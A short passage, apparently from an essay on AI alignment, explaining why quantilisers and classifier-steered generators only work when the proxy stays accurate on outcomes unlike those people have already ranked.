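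That distance depends on what people want from the system. Steering works well for faces partly because ordinary photographs contain so many of them. One critic predicts that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces when steered by a face classifier. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has the same limitation, since it can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 100,000. That is enough for someone who wants a better flat than she would find in an afternoon, but finding a cure that no chemist has thought of takes a much harder search, and therefore a proxy that is accurate for outcomes unlike any that people have ranked.
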